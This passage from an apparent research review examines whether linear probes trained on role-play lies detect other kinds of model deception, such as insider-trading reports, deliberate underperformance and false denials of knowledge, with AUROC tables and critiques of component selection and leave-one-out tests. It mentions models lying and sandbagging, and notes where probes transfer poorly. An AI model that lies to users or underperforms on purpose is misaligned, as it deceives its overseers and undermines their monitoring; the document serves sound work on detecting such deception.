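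They first found the 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. They then searched for a small group of components that transfers well, adding one at a time and always choosing the one that most improved AUROC on the new dataset. The probe's weights came only from role-play lies, but the choice of components used labelled examples from the new dataset. The search kept between 8 and 15 components on average.

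One version needed no labels from the new dataset. A language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described how the two groups differed, and rated how well that difference would generalise. The researchers kept the 19 components that got the top rating in two separate runs.

| Probe | Insider trading report | Underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play lies, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
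| Role-play lies, components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play lies, components chosen with labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The table omits the second insider-trading dataset, where the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 and left little room for improvement.

In the third row, weights learned from role-play alone nearly match a probe trained on the new lies. This is weaker evidence of a shared signal than it seems. Even if the role-play weights had random signs, about half of the 100 components would have the right sign for the new lies by chance, and the search could keep only those. Testing on examples that the search had not used does not remove this advantage.

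Another of Yoo and Skapars' results suggests that it matters. When they chose the components that a probe trained on the underperformance data weighted most heavily, and then learned new weights from the role-play data, the AUROC fell below 0.5. At least some informative components must therefore relate to lying in opposite ways in the two datasets, and the search could avoid them.

The second row is better evidence because its components were chosen without labels from the new lies. On insider trading, this method closes 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the label-guided search, but on underperformance it closes only 25%. The components that the ordinary probe relied on most transferred no better than the full set of activations. This supports the explanation that training on one kind of lie can obscure a signal that would transfer. But the study covers one small model and one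 source of training lies, and the gain was modest on the dataset that differed most from role-play.

### Leaving one kind of lie out

The most direct way to tell a signal shared by all kinds of lie from a sum of signals specific to each kind is to train on several kinds and test on one left out of training. The sum should fail on the kind left out.

Al Zami and colleagues did this for Llama 3.3 70B with the five prompted datasets from Liars' Bench and a set of instruction pairs. They trained on five of the six datasets at a time and tested on the sixth.

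| Training data | Mean AUROC on other datasets | Mean without the false denials of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | 0.732 | 0.758 |
| Five datasets | 0.850 | 0.915 |

The probe's average of 0.915 on datasets left out of its training is hard to explain if it only adds up unrelated signals. Ying and colleagues cite a similar result from Liu and colleagues, who studied probes for true and false statements. Probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while those trained on more than 40 datasets transferred reliably.

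The false denials are the exception. The probe trained on five datasets scored only about 0.53 on them, if the other five scores are the same in both averages. A probe trained on instruction pairs alone scored 0.936 at the same layer, so adding more kinds of lie seems to have made false denials harder to detect. The dataset is an odd test because its wording affects scores so strongly that some random directions do almost as well. Still, variety in training helped least with the false denials, which differ most from the other lies.

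More variety also did not help when Al Zami and colleagues built their direction from role-play. Using all 150 questions gave an average AUROC of 0.881 over the five prompted datasets, compared with 0.911 for the best single family of ten questions. They picked that family after seeing the scores, which biases the comparison in its favour, but the result shows that pooling questions does not necessarily bring out a general signal.

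Leaving out a dataset is also an easier test for a probe than leaving out a motive. When the denials of hazardous knowledge are left out, the training data still includes wrong answers to hazardous questions, and both come from prompts with a harmful purpose. Insider trading, the convincing game and instructed deception all involve prompts that encourage lying. A probe could do well on each left-out dataset because a similar one stayed in the training data.

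A stricter test would leave every lie told for one reason, such as pleasing the user, out of the probe's training data and keep the questions and answer format the same across motives. The closest existing result comes from probes trained only on plain true and false statements, which scored 0.62 on sycophantic lies in the 70B assistant. Training the probes on lies told to escape blame or gain money as well, but not on lies told to please, would show whether they learn something about lying that carries over to a new motive.
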